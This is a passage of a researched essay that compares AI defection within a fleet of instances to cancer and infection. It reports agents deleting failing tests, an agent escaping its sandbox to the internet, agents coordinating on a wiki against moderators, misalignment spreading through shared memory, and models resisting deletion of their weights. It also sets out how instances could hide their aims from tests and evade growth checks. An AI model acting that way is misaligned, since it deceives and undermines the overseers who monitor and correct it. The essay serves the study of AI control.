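Suppose instead that all million copies share a flaw, which has a one in a million chance of making every copy defect and otherwise does nothing. The average number of defectors is one in both cases. With independent failures, at least one copy will probably defect, but nearly a million sound copies would remain to deal with it. The shared flaw is very unlikely to cause any defection, but if it did, no sound copies would be left.

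Real copies would fall in between, and those with the same weights are probably much closer to the shared case. Even different models are not fully independent. Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors, and similar weaknesses to attack, in models from different companies. If a consolidated AI merged several companies' models, those models would still have some flaws in common.

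A flaw shared by every copy may cause defection only when something in a copy's context triggers it. If one context in 10,000 contains the trigger, about 100 of a million copies will defect while the others appear healthy. But any of the others would also defect after reading the same text, so the number of copies that appear healthy is weak evidence of how many are safe.

If every copy defects at once, no copy gains an advantage over the others, so the event is more like the whole AI changing its mind than like cancer. The change harms people who relied on the AI, or sets back the goals it had before. A closer comparison is a person who decides to break a promise, since none of the person's cells has defected.

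### How a planning instance differs from a tumour cell

A tumour cell can't foresee that killing the body will kill its own descendants. An AI instance that can plan might recognise that rapid growth would attract attention or use up computers it needs. It could keep its numbers low, behave well during tests and wait for a better opportunity. It might not even need to multiply, since one instance with access to the scheduler could do more damage than thousands without it. A check for unusual growth alone would miss such an instance, although it could catch harmful behaviour that spread without planning.

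An instance's patience depends partly on what it cares about. If it cares only about its score in the current session, it has no reason to hide its aims in order to stay in use, so ordinary tests are more likely to expose it. An instance that also cares about later instances has a reason to hide its aims and to help those instances. Concern for other copies may therefore prevent rivalry among them while making a joint defection harder to detect.

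A consolidated AI could also deter an instance or bargain with it, because an instance, unlike a tumour, can foresee consequences. Hao and Ho trained models to identify with their weights. These models often refused to let an operator delete the weights, but they approved 74% of shutdowns in which an identical copy would carry on. A consolidated AI might persuade an instance like this to stop by keeping a copy of it. This would not work on an instance that cared only about its current process, since the process would still end.

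Planning and blind growth can also combine. An instance might work out how to get around a check and leave instructions for later instances, which would follow them without knowing their purpose. If those instances finish more tasks as a result, the scheduler could spread the instructions just as it spread the tip about deleting tests.

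## Could an instance, subagent or fork survive on its own?

An instance can leave instructions for its successors only while something keeps starting new instances. If the AI or its owner switches off the computers, the whole lineage stops. Like a part that separates from an organism, an instance can outlast the whole only if it can survive alone and has somewhere to live.

### What a running AI needs

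An AI needs its weights, hardware to run them on, a way to pay for the hardware and electricity, and access to tools and networks.

The weights are files, so anyone with access can copy them, but running them can be harder. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, lists the openly released Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 763 billion weights in its catalogue, *Models*. At one byte each, they fill 763 gigabytes, which requires a server with several specialised chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 14 gigabytes and fit on one good desktop graphics card, so the smaller model can run on far more machines.

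The company that runs an AI or its customers usually pay for its computing, but an AI could in principle earn money or steal computing time. An AI needs tools and networks more to spread than to keep running. Without a connection, it can keep running but can't look for new hardware or send a copy anywhere.

| Need | Instance in a central data centre | Subagent with no access to its weights | Fork held by another party | Robot or remote site with its own hardware |
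|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The host holds them, though an instance with enough access might copy them | Out of reach | The other party has a full copy | On board, if the model is small enough |
| Hardware | The host's | The host's, for as long as the task lasts | The other party's, or rented | Its own, until it breaks |
| Payment | The host or its customers | The parent AI's budget | The other party | Mainly power and repairs |
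| Tools and networks | Whatever the host allows | Whatever the parent AI passes on | Whatever the other party allows | Its own sensors or machinery, perhaps with no connection |

An instance in a data centre most resembles a tumour cell. It can gain resources at the expense of other instances, but it stops running when the data centre does. A tumour cell carries a full set of the body's DNA, which is how one dog's tumour could keep growing in other dogs. An instance would need a copy of its weights to continue on other hardware in a similar way. A subagent that can't reach its weights is more like a mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes.

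The fork is closest to a free-living cell, because it can run and multiply whether or not the original AI still exists. A robot or remote site might keep running alone for years, but it can't multiply without more hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a modest example from East Africa, where farmers get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf. The model runs on the phone without a signal, so it would still work if its developer disappeared, though it would be lost with the phone.

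### How quickly can a host stop its instances?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which connects every research job that runs a model. If the system goes down, it also stops the models, so an instance couldn't escape simply by crashing it.

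*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the halt takes effect in the machinery that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on whether a researcher remembered to write a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because that machinery checks whether a job has permission to run and briefly stores the answer. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

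The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, and the decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, a research agent used a flaw in its training environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. Stopping the job was enough because the agent, though it had reached the internet, was still running on OpenAI's computers.

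A halt order would not stop someone else from running a copy of the weights on their own machine, so instances depend most on a central host while it has the only copy. The risk of a copy ending up outside the host's control is probably greatest where an instance has wide access to the host's own systems. OpenAI's employees, for example, use unreleased models that can access the company's source code and internal infrastructure. Instances depend on the host mostly because of where they run, though a designer could also create this dependence on purpose.

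### What if nobody pays?

A part that multiplies on someone else's computers also runs up a computing bill. The forum post *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* imagines a model that behaves as its developer intended in all but one of every 100,000 outputs. Companies run it in loops, feeding each output back to the model as its next prompt. Usually the model notices a misaligned output at the next step and refuses to go on, but one misaligned output in 100,000 leads it to continue in the same way. This produces one stable misaligned loop in every 10 billion runs, or about one a day if people run the model 10 billion times a day. Eventually, the model in one of these loops gets the idea of starting new loops with the same prompt.

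The percentages are invented, but they show how testing could miss the problem. At these rates, the imaginary developer's billion tests before release would produce an average of only 0.1 stable loops, so the developer would probably see none.

One commenter called the result "AGI cancer" and argued that it would stop on its own, because the loops use up their payer's computing budget without doing any of the assigned work. When the budget reaches zero, the system saves every instance's state and shuts them all down.

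This argument is strongest when the process grows fast. Suppose each instance costs a dollar an hour and the number of instances doubles every hour, starting from one. A budget of $10,000 runs out during the 14th hour, and one of $100,000 runs out during the 17th. But a process that used only 1% of a fleet's computing time would never exhaust the budget, and its cost might look like ordinary overhead.

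Other commenters asked how the company would notice the copies multiplying. The copies might keep doing useful work, much as HIV can replicate for years in someone who still feels well. The instances that delete failing tests are a worse case, because they finish more tasks per dollar than honest instances. Anyone who judged them by cost per task would give them more money. In a consolidated AI, the scheduler might control the budget, and if it already favours the defectors, the budget won't limit them.

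The check also fails if the agents can run at somebody else's expense. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, list several ways they might do this. Agents could steal the access keys to a company's AI account and use them to run more agents, or hack into computers and install an openly released model there. Criminals already take over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. A victim who notices will cut the agents off, but by then they may have found another victim. An agent that earned its own income would have no outside payer to cut it off.

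An instance might also survive running out of money. In the commenter's own account, the system saves each instance to disk before the instance shuts down. The saved instance does nothing, like a dormant bacterial spore, but the loop could start again if someone restored it without checking what it had been doing.

### Forks that people keep alive

Openly released models already persist apart from their developers. Anyone can download the weights, change them and publish the result, and the developer can't recall the copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to trace which descended from which. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants, in a family tree spanning five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tuned copies and 13 as compressed versions.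 Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own.

Other families are far larger. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and about 180 to 210 more appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba puts the total above 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

Modified versions of a model do not always keep the developer's restraints. In October 2026, Hugging Face listed 7.52 million downloads for Alibaba's original Qwen3.8-27B and 1.73 million for one modified version with "Uncensored" in its name. Laufer and colleagues found that licences also tended to become more permissive from parent model to descendant, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms.

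Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutations would have the opposite effect, since each model would drift from the parent in its own direction. The forks seem to change in similar directions because the people who make them want similar things. The comparison used the models' published descriptions rather than their weights, so the resemblance may partly reflect how people label their work.

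None of this shows a model sustaining itself. People choose which forks to make, store the files, pay for the computers and fix what breaks, which in Boudry's terms is breeding. Forks today resemble cells in a laboratory culture, which can live outside the body because someone feeds them. Most forks get little attention. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of the entries on the site account for 99.2% of downloads.

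An instance could leave a consolidated AI more easily if the AI ran on public weights, because the instance wouldn't have to smuggle them out. It would need only its notes and instructions, and someone else's computer with the same model on it. It might not even need the same model if its persona could move to different weights.

### How many agents would it take?

Crawley and Tanaka cite tests in which language models hacked into other computers and copied themselves there without help. But an escaped lineage would still die out if owners deleted its copies faster than new ones appeared.

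Crawley and Tanaka model this as a population of N agents. An agent counts as a member only if it is running and can help to add others, so copying the weights or breaking into a computer is not enough by itself. In each round, the agents make a joint attempt to gain resources, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile, the group loses a fraction μ of its members because someone detects them, shuts them down or stops paying. The average change per round is

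N[κp(N) − μ],

so the population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ.

If each agent works alone, its chance of success doesn't depend on how many others there are. Ten agents and ten thousand agents will then either both grow in number or both decline. Collaboration changes this. The model treats an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a fixed amount and resolves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise have failed. If the amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents, then

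p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents that someone has tested, and β measures how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population at which gains balance losses:

N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the paper's main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of failures, so 32 agents succeed about 12% of the time, and it takes about 463 to reach 20%. If a success added one agent for every two in the group and the group lost a tenth of its members each round, 16 agents would shrink by 5% a round on average, while 1,000 would grow by about 1%. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect.

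The 463 figure rests on weak numbers. The two success rates are illustrative. For β, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the best-fitting values ran from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents to a group. Values of β in that range would put the example's threshold anywhere from about 90 to 1,800 agents.

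The model's result is even more sensitive to losses. If the group lost members twice as fast, it would need a success rate of 40% to grow, and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 1.7 million. The model may also make a takeoff look easier than it would be, because it assumes that the group never runs out of computers to take over and that the fraction lost stays the same as the group grows, although a large group is probably easier to notice.

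Crawley and Tanaka test some other assumptions themselves. If the agents share a bottleneck, such as a single coordinator, the threshold rises to about 550 in one version, and for low values of β no group of any size can grow. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, only groups of between about 761 and 2,610 agents grow. The existence of a threshold is therefore more plausible than any particular value for it, and the paper does not establish that today's agents are near such a threshold.

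It does give a reason to distrust small tests. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend enlarging groups gradually in controlled settings and measuring at each step how much more the agents can do.

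A tumour can start from one cell, but in this example a single defecting agent would probably disappear before it could multiply. If a flaw shared by 10,000 copies made them all defect at once, and they worked together, they would start with more than 20 times the 463 agents they needed.

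## Could defection spread between instances through messages and shared memory?

A harmful habit can spread between instances that are already running, because they can pick it up by reading. It therefore doesn't need more hardware to gain carriers, unlike a group of agents that grows by taking over computers. One instance writes a note, and another reads it, changes what it does, and writes something similar. This doesn't require copying or altering any weights. The tip about deleting failing tests could spread this way even if the scheduler never started another instance.

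Suppose that 20 instances read each note before it disappears, that 10% of them take up the habit, and that each of those writes 0.4 further notes on average. Every note then leads to

20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8

new ones, and the habit dies out. If 40 instances read each note, the figure is 1.6, and a single note leads to about 110 notes in the tenth round. An instance that acts on a note but writes nothing may do damage, but it doesn't help the habit to spread.

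### Is this more like a tumour or an infection?

Defection could spread through text between instances even when neither descends from the other, whereas a tumour's mutation passes only from a cell to its daughters. Text could change a whole fleet in the time it takes to read a file. The change is also easier to undo, because an instance may go back to its old behaviour once the text has left its context, while a mutated cell normally stays mutated.

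Defection that spreads through messages or shared memory is more like a viral infection than a transmissible cancer. A message or stored note does nothing until a model reads it, much as a virus does nothing until it enters a cell. Transmissible cancers, such as the dog tumour, spread between bodies as living cells, which is more like an AI copying its weights to another machine.

But infections come from outside, whereas an instance could have invented the tip itself. Raymond Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology* suggests that prions may be a better comparison than viruses. A prion is a misfolded protein that can arise spontaneously and then spread by making existing proteins misfold in the same way. Neither comparison is complete, because an instance can also combine two tips or improve one on purpose.

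Defection is cancer-like only if the harmful change itself causes the spread, so a tip that spreads between instances only because it happened to be at the top of a shared memory file would not count.

### The agents that met on a wiki

Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions about figures on public statistics sites. Agents that were further along wrote down questions and answers for those behind them, although nobody had asked them to cooperate. When moderators began deleting pages, one agent pointed the others to a backup. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment.

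The wiki's records show what each agent wrote and what it could have read beforehand. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used them to study how much the agents copied one another. They focused on 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. Half of these were active for two hours or less, and when an agent's run ended, only its notes on the wiki remained.

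The study tracks three choices agents made: which page to write on, what username to take and how to word a message. Agents picked each option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. They chose a page about a fifth of the time if it made up a fifth of the last 100 entries in the list of recent edits. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", so did about 20% of new ones. For wording, the page mattered most. When one form was more common on the page and another was more common in recent edits, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

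The model of wording gives the probability that an agent writes form A instead of form B as

P(A) = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ.

Here ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page. The chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B is μ₁, and the chance that it writes B after seeing only A is μ₂. Equivalently, the agent follows its own habit with probability μ₁ + μ₂ and copies the page the rest of the time. Habit accounted for about 28% of choices on matters such as capital letters, but only 9% for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, such as "R4" for the fourth round. An early writer therefore has the most influence over new terms and procedures, where the model has no habit to follow.

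Similar models cover the other two choices. In the model of pages, an agent opens a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one at random from the last 100 edits. This model predicts that 8.4% of pages will attract at least ten usernames and 0.5% at least 40. The real figures were 9.7% and 0.7%. In the model of usernames, agents copy pieces of recent names and invent a new piece 7% of the time. This model produces 252 distinct pieces, against 256 in the data. The researchers chose the 7% partly to reproduce that number, which weakens this match as evidence. The same setting also gives roughly the right frequencies for the other pieces, which is more informative.

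None of these models includes usefulness or a goal. The conventions seem to have spread much as baby names do, without any advantage over the alternatives, so they would not count as cancer-like defection.

Copying may not explain all of the resemblance. The logs don't record what the agents read, and agents with the same task might make the same choice independently. For example, "OECD" became a common part of usernames on 20 June, but the OECD was one of the sources for the test questions. The study measured pages, names and wording, so it doesn't show whether harmful conduct spreads by the same rule. In a separate incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 90% of 533 agents active on a shared message board quickly joined the group's misconduct, partly to help their "peers".

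Agents do not always influence one another this much. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the agents mostly kept their own habits. No agent had lasting influence over the others, and no consensus formed. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory, which the wiki's pages did provide, but the two groups of agents also differed in other ways, including their tasks.

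### Do agents follow the majority?

Laboratory experiments can control what each agent sees. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, mostly in groups of 50 copies of one model. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which of the pair to support, with no memory of its earlier choices.

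The probability that an agent picked the opinion it leaned towards was close to

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The share of the group that holds this opinion, minus the share that holds the other, is m. The strength of the agent's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it responds to the majority.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the opinion it leans towards 69% of the time. If only five of the 50 agents hold that opinion, the figure drops to 8%. The group then tends to stay where it is, with about 94% supporting the opinion that every member leans against. This can happen only if β is above 1 and h is below

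√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

which is about 0.27 when β is 2. With a stronger leaning, the group drifts back to the opinion its members prefer.

Groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. A temporary push sometimes had a lasting effect. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the researchers removed those agents. No agent remembered the push, but its effect persisted through the opinions on display. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

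These agents saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments, and the researchers turned the models' reasoning off or down to a minimum. The pairs included cats versus dogs, so "misalignment" here means only that a group settled on an opinion contrary to its usual leaning.

The size of a group can also change the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same word from two options, using their memory of recent meetings. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a model's bias, reverse it or create one where single agents had none. A single agent running one Llama model preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about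 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues simulated the large groups using probabilities measured in the models. If the result holds for real fleets, testing one instance, or even five, could give a misleading picture of how a thousand would behave.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether interacting with a malicious agent changes an agent's own traits, which neither of the previous experiments did. They ran more than 3,500 three-player games with four models. In each game, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate. A questionnaire measured one ordinary player's traits before and after the game. The other two players were either both ordinary, or one benevolent and one malicious. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

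| Model | Agreeableness, ordinary opponents | Agreeableness, mixed opponents | Machiavellianism, ordinary opponents | Machiavellianism, mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Playing the games changed some models even without a malicious player, so that player's effect is the difference in results between games with and without it. By that measure, Llama and DeepSeek picked up bad traits from the malicious player, while the other two models barely changed. The questionnaire records a model's self-description, which may differ from how the model would act in another task.

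### Do personas try to spread?

In 2025, people began passing AI personas to one another as text. Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes users who believed they had "awakened" a persona, usually in ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Many posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also made "spores", records that let someone restore a particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

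Lopez went looking for such accounts, so the survey can't show how common they are. It does support the idea that a persona can move between models without a transfer of weights. It is harder to tell whether the persona tries to spread. Lopez considers whether these personas deliberately recruit people, because users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, especially spirals. But chatbots that run on the same weights would probably produce similar themes anyway. Lopez thinks it more likely that the spread is mostly accidental, and that some texts happen to make people repost them.

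One commenter objected that this leaves out the users. Users who believe a persona is sentient and in distress may spread its messages out of misguided kindness, and an explanation has to include why they found the text convincing. Another commenter replied that the texts that spread best will contain claims of sentience and distress whether or not they are true.

Douglas argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely want only friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads in a way that harms its users, so its intentions would be poor evidence of how dangerous the pattern is. If people start blocking such personas, Douglas suggests checking whether any workarounds look like careful reasoning or like the survival of whichever variants happened to get through.

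He also expects the route by which a pattern spreads to affect how much harm it does. A persona that depends on a long relationship requires its user to stay well enough to keep coming back, just as the dog tumour benefits from a living dog. A text that spreads through files or training data does not depend on a user staying well. In a consolidated AI, a tip in a shared file is like such a text, because it can keep spreading after the instance that wrote it has failed and shut down, without any person deciding to pass it on.

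### Could an AI's motives change while it is in use?

An instance could leave the tip about deleting tests without any harmful motive. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that harmful motives might spread too. In its scenario, an AI behaves well in testing, but once it is in use, a few instances get unusually ambitious tasks that the tests did not cover, and one of them adopts a long-term goal its developers would reject. That instance has a reason to recruit others, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if more instances work towards it. An instance that wants only a high score on its current task has no such reason. Long-term goals could therefore become more common than the desire for high scores, even if they rarely arise, because the instances that hold them would write more notes for other instances.

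Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes other ways such a goal might arise. An AI that hides a mistake may then have to hide the cover-up too. An AI that learned to seek reward may discover that nobody is giving out rewards any more, and have to work out what it wants instead. The essay calls its analysis speculative. It also suggests that recruitment might fail because an instance that cares only about its own reward would readily report another instance.

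There are more arguments about this kind of spread than observations of it. Redwood Research's main real-world example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait became common while Grok was in use, but Redwood Research doesn't estimate how many instances picked it up from earlier posts and how many were responding to a shared cause. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used prompts to make the first instance misaligned. Later unmodified instances acted on goals left in memory in 58% of runs, or 18% when the prompt described only values.

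This is evidence that a goal can pass from one instance to another through text. It doesn't show that a well-behaved AI would develop such a goal. Redwood Research considered consistent, hostile misalignment of this kind "still quite unlikely" in the AIs of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expected the risk to grow. Of the company reports Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread for a particular model.

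### What would stop the spread?

Separate memories reduce the number of instances that read each note. If a thousand instances are split evenly among ten files instead of sharing one, a harmful tip in one file reaches at most 100 of them, unless something carries it between files.

Starting instances fresh helps only if the shared text is also cleared. Every agent on the wiki started fresh, but conventions still passed from one group to the next because the pages remained after the agents that wrote them were gone. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia argue that this turnover made the agents easier to steer, since none of them remembered a time before the current conventions.

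Using different models may reduce the share of readers that take up a habit. Two of the four models in the games hardly changed, and in the word experiments, different models sometimes settled on different words. But both conformity studies used groups of a single model, so they can't show how a mixed group would behave. Any model can also understand plain instructions, and some of the personas Lopez describes moved from one company's models to another's.

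Making each instance more stable is another option, but reminding it of its instructions can backfire. When Chang and colleagues kept repeating the original instructions, Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points. When they also added statements about the good traits the model had shown before the game, agreeableness fell by only 6 points. The repeated instructions described the model as "a competitive game player", which may partly explain the harm.

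Separating instances makes the whole less capable, because they can no longer learn from a shared memory. On the wiki, copying gave new agents a common vocabulary and led them to the pages where they could find help. Suppose one software instance takes 50 hours to find a real improvement. If all the instances share one file, the whole fleet can use it. If they are split into ten groups with separate files, each group has to find the improvement itself, which could take up to 500 hours in total, or go without. If the company shared every tip that helps instances finish tasks faster, it would also spread the tip about deleting tests.

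## Could the whole system find and remove defectors, and at what cost?

Splitting up a shared memory slows the spread of a bad habit, but the instances that already have the habit keep running. A consolidated AI would also need a way to remove them, such as deleting every instance at regular intervals, whether or not the instance has done anything wrong.

### Testing one state and copying it

Shulman proposed a scheme of this kind in his 2010 paper on software copies of human minds. An operator saves the state of one mind, then puts copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Every later copy starts from the same saved state, so the test results on loyalty apply to all of them. The operator deletes each copy after a short period of work, before experience can change its values, and starts a fresh one. Shulman thought billions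 of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with matching values, and that there would be enough to assign one to every other resident.

The scheme might be a net gain on short jobs. People work much better when they are rested and undistracted, so an operator could save a mind's state when it is most alert and start every job from that state. Shulman guessed that this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

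Each step has a rough counterpart in the body:

| Step in Shulman's scheme | Restraint in bodies | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Start every copy from one saved state | Each animal grows from a single cell | Nobody tests an egg in advance. Selection removes bad ones after they have developed. |
| Keep the saved state apart from working copies | An early germline | Saving a working copy as a new starting point would break the separation. |
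| Run each copy briefly | Most cells can divide only a limited number of times | A tumour can rebuild its chromosome ends. A copy would have to get round whoever runs it. |
| Delete copies on schedule | Programmed cell death | A mutation can disable a cell's own death machinery. Deletion comes from outside the copy. |
| Observe copies and stage tests | The immune system | Immune cells mostly judge a cell by what it displays on its surface. Testers might read a copy's internal workings. |

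The gut lining may be the closest match to the whole scheme. *The real war on cancer* (Nunney, 2012) describes an older suggestion that a fast-dividing tissue could limit cancer by relying on a few stem cells in fixed places. When one of these divides, one daughter cell remains a stem cell and the other becomes a working cell. The gut soon sheds its working cells, along with any mutations they have acquired.

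Longer jobs weaken the scheme. If a task takes more time than a copy is allowed, Shulman would let the copy learn what it needs, then save its new state and use that for the rest of the work. The new state also preserves anything else that changed in the meantime, as if a lung cell could pass its mutations to the next generation. The operator would have to repeat the tests for every such state. If the tests miss a flaw in the original state, every copy has it, so their failures are correlated.

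Shulman also considered groups that don't trust each other, which would matter if a consolidated AI formed by merging systems from rival developers. He suggested joint inspection teams with a member from each group. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Regularly resetting the team to a saved state would erase its memory of any secrets it had seen, so each group could safely let the inspectors in.

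### What does a reset lose?

The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, replied that a group that allows only brief copies of one mind would innovate much less. Copies adapt to the tasks they work on, and there may be no easy way to combine their adaptations in a single mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Keeping the specialists avoids this loss but leaves many lineages to test, each of which has had time to change.

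Research on merging neural networks partly supports Hanson. The usual method takes several specialist models trained from the same starting model and combines the changes that training made to their weights. *Learning Not To Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) reports that merged models often do worse than the specialists that went into them. In one test, adding the changes from seven other image specialists at full strength cut the accuracy of a model that recognised images of digits from 97.6% to 41.0%. When Ramesh and colleagues first adjusted the seven so that each had less effect outside its own task, accuracy fell only to 94.9%. This was a stress test, since merging methods usually scale or trim the changes, but it suggests that engineers can reduce the problem Hanson described.

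More specialised copies may also be harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image specialists after 256 and 2,048 steps of training. The longer training raised their average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but with several merging methods, the merged model was about 3% less accurate than one made from the specialists with less training. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the benefit of merging comes from the first few specialists. None of this work deals with loyalty. A merge could transfer a specialist's unwanted behaviour along with its skills, so the merged model would need testing too.

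AI agents can also pass on in writing what they have learned. Anthropic describes a coding system that cleared an agent's context between sessions and started a fresh agent with a structured handover. This made the system more complicated, slower and more expensive. The engineers used resets to get better software, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so they dropped the resets. A company that wanted resets for safety might have to keep paying for them long after they stopped improving the work.

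A handover can also defeat the purpose of a reset. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation pressed them to favour the environment instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the wrong goal, but newer models stayed almost exactly on course for 30 steps. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

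In a harder version, several models bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones that the earlier agent had bought. A fresh instance inherits unfinished work as well as notes, and that work can reflect the old goal. Menon and colleagues ran each set-up only ten times, and the results varied a good deal from run to run.

Hanson also doubted that making copies more loyal would be worthwhile. Evolution has long fitted people for loyal teams, so making minds even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought contracts could achieve most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation to stop once it could no longer pay for its computing time. Copies would already need property rights to protect themselves from outsiders, and applying the same rules among themselves would add little expense.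 But checks would still be needed to detect copies that break their contracts.

### Can a tester tell whether a copy is loyal?

Hanson expected differences in values to take a lot of work to find, because a mind's values may not be stored separately from the rest of it. But Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution run by AI could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

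Even if a goal is perfectly preserved, they note, its meaning can drift, because its wording depends on concepts that may change as an AI learns. Suppose an AI with the goal of preserving democracy decides, after years of work, that citizens no longer need to vote because a model can predict their votes. That conclusion could reflect either learning or drift.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original AI in storage and starting fresh copies of it to judge such cases. A decision is suspect if it plainly contradicts what the original said it wanted, if the original rejects an accurate summary of it, or if copies reach different verdicts after hearing the same arguments in a different order. But a summary that omits one crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible. If the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose a safe but second-best option and keep its AIs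 away from the question.

For routine checks, testers could place a copy in simulated emergencies and see what it does. A disloyal copy might behave well because it recognises the simulation. But if the testers are at least as capable as the copy, they should be able to notice and remove the clues that reveal the simulation.

Some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, a copy could plan to rebel only when it sees the factors of one enormous number. Nobody can compute these factors today, so testers could not show them to the copy, but the copy could check them by multiplication if they ever appeared. Several years of real experience would also be hard to fake. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a copy whenever it recognized a situation as unprecedented, and would use tools that read its internal computations.

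Reading those computations could be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues illustrate this with openly made-up numbers, assuming that a human-level AI needs 50 days to understand 50,000 of a model's weights. Having such an AI examine all of its own weights would then cost between 0.01 and 100 times as much as training it did. An institution could routinely check each new saved state at the low end of that range, but even a rich one could do so only rarely at the high end.

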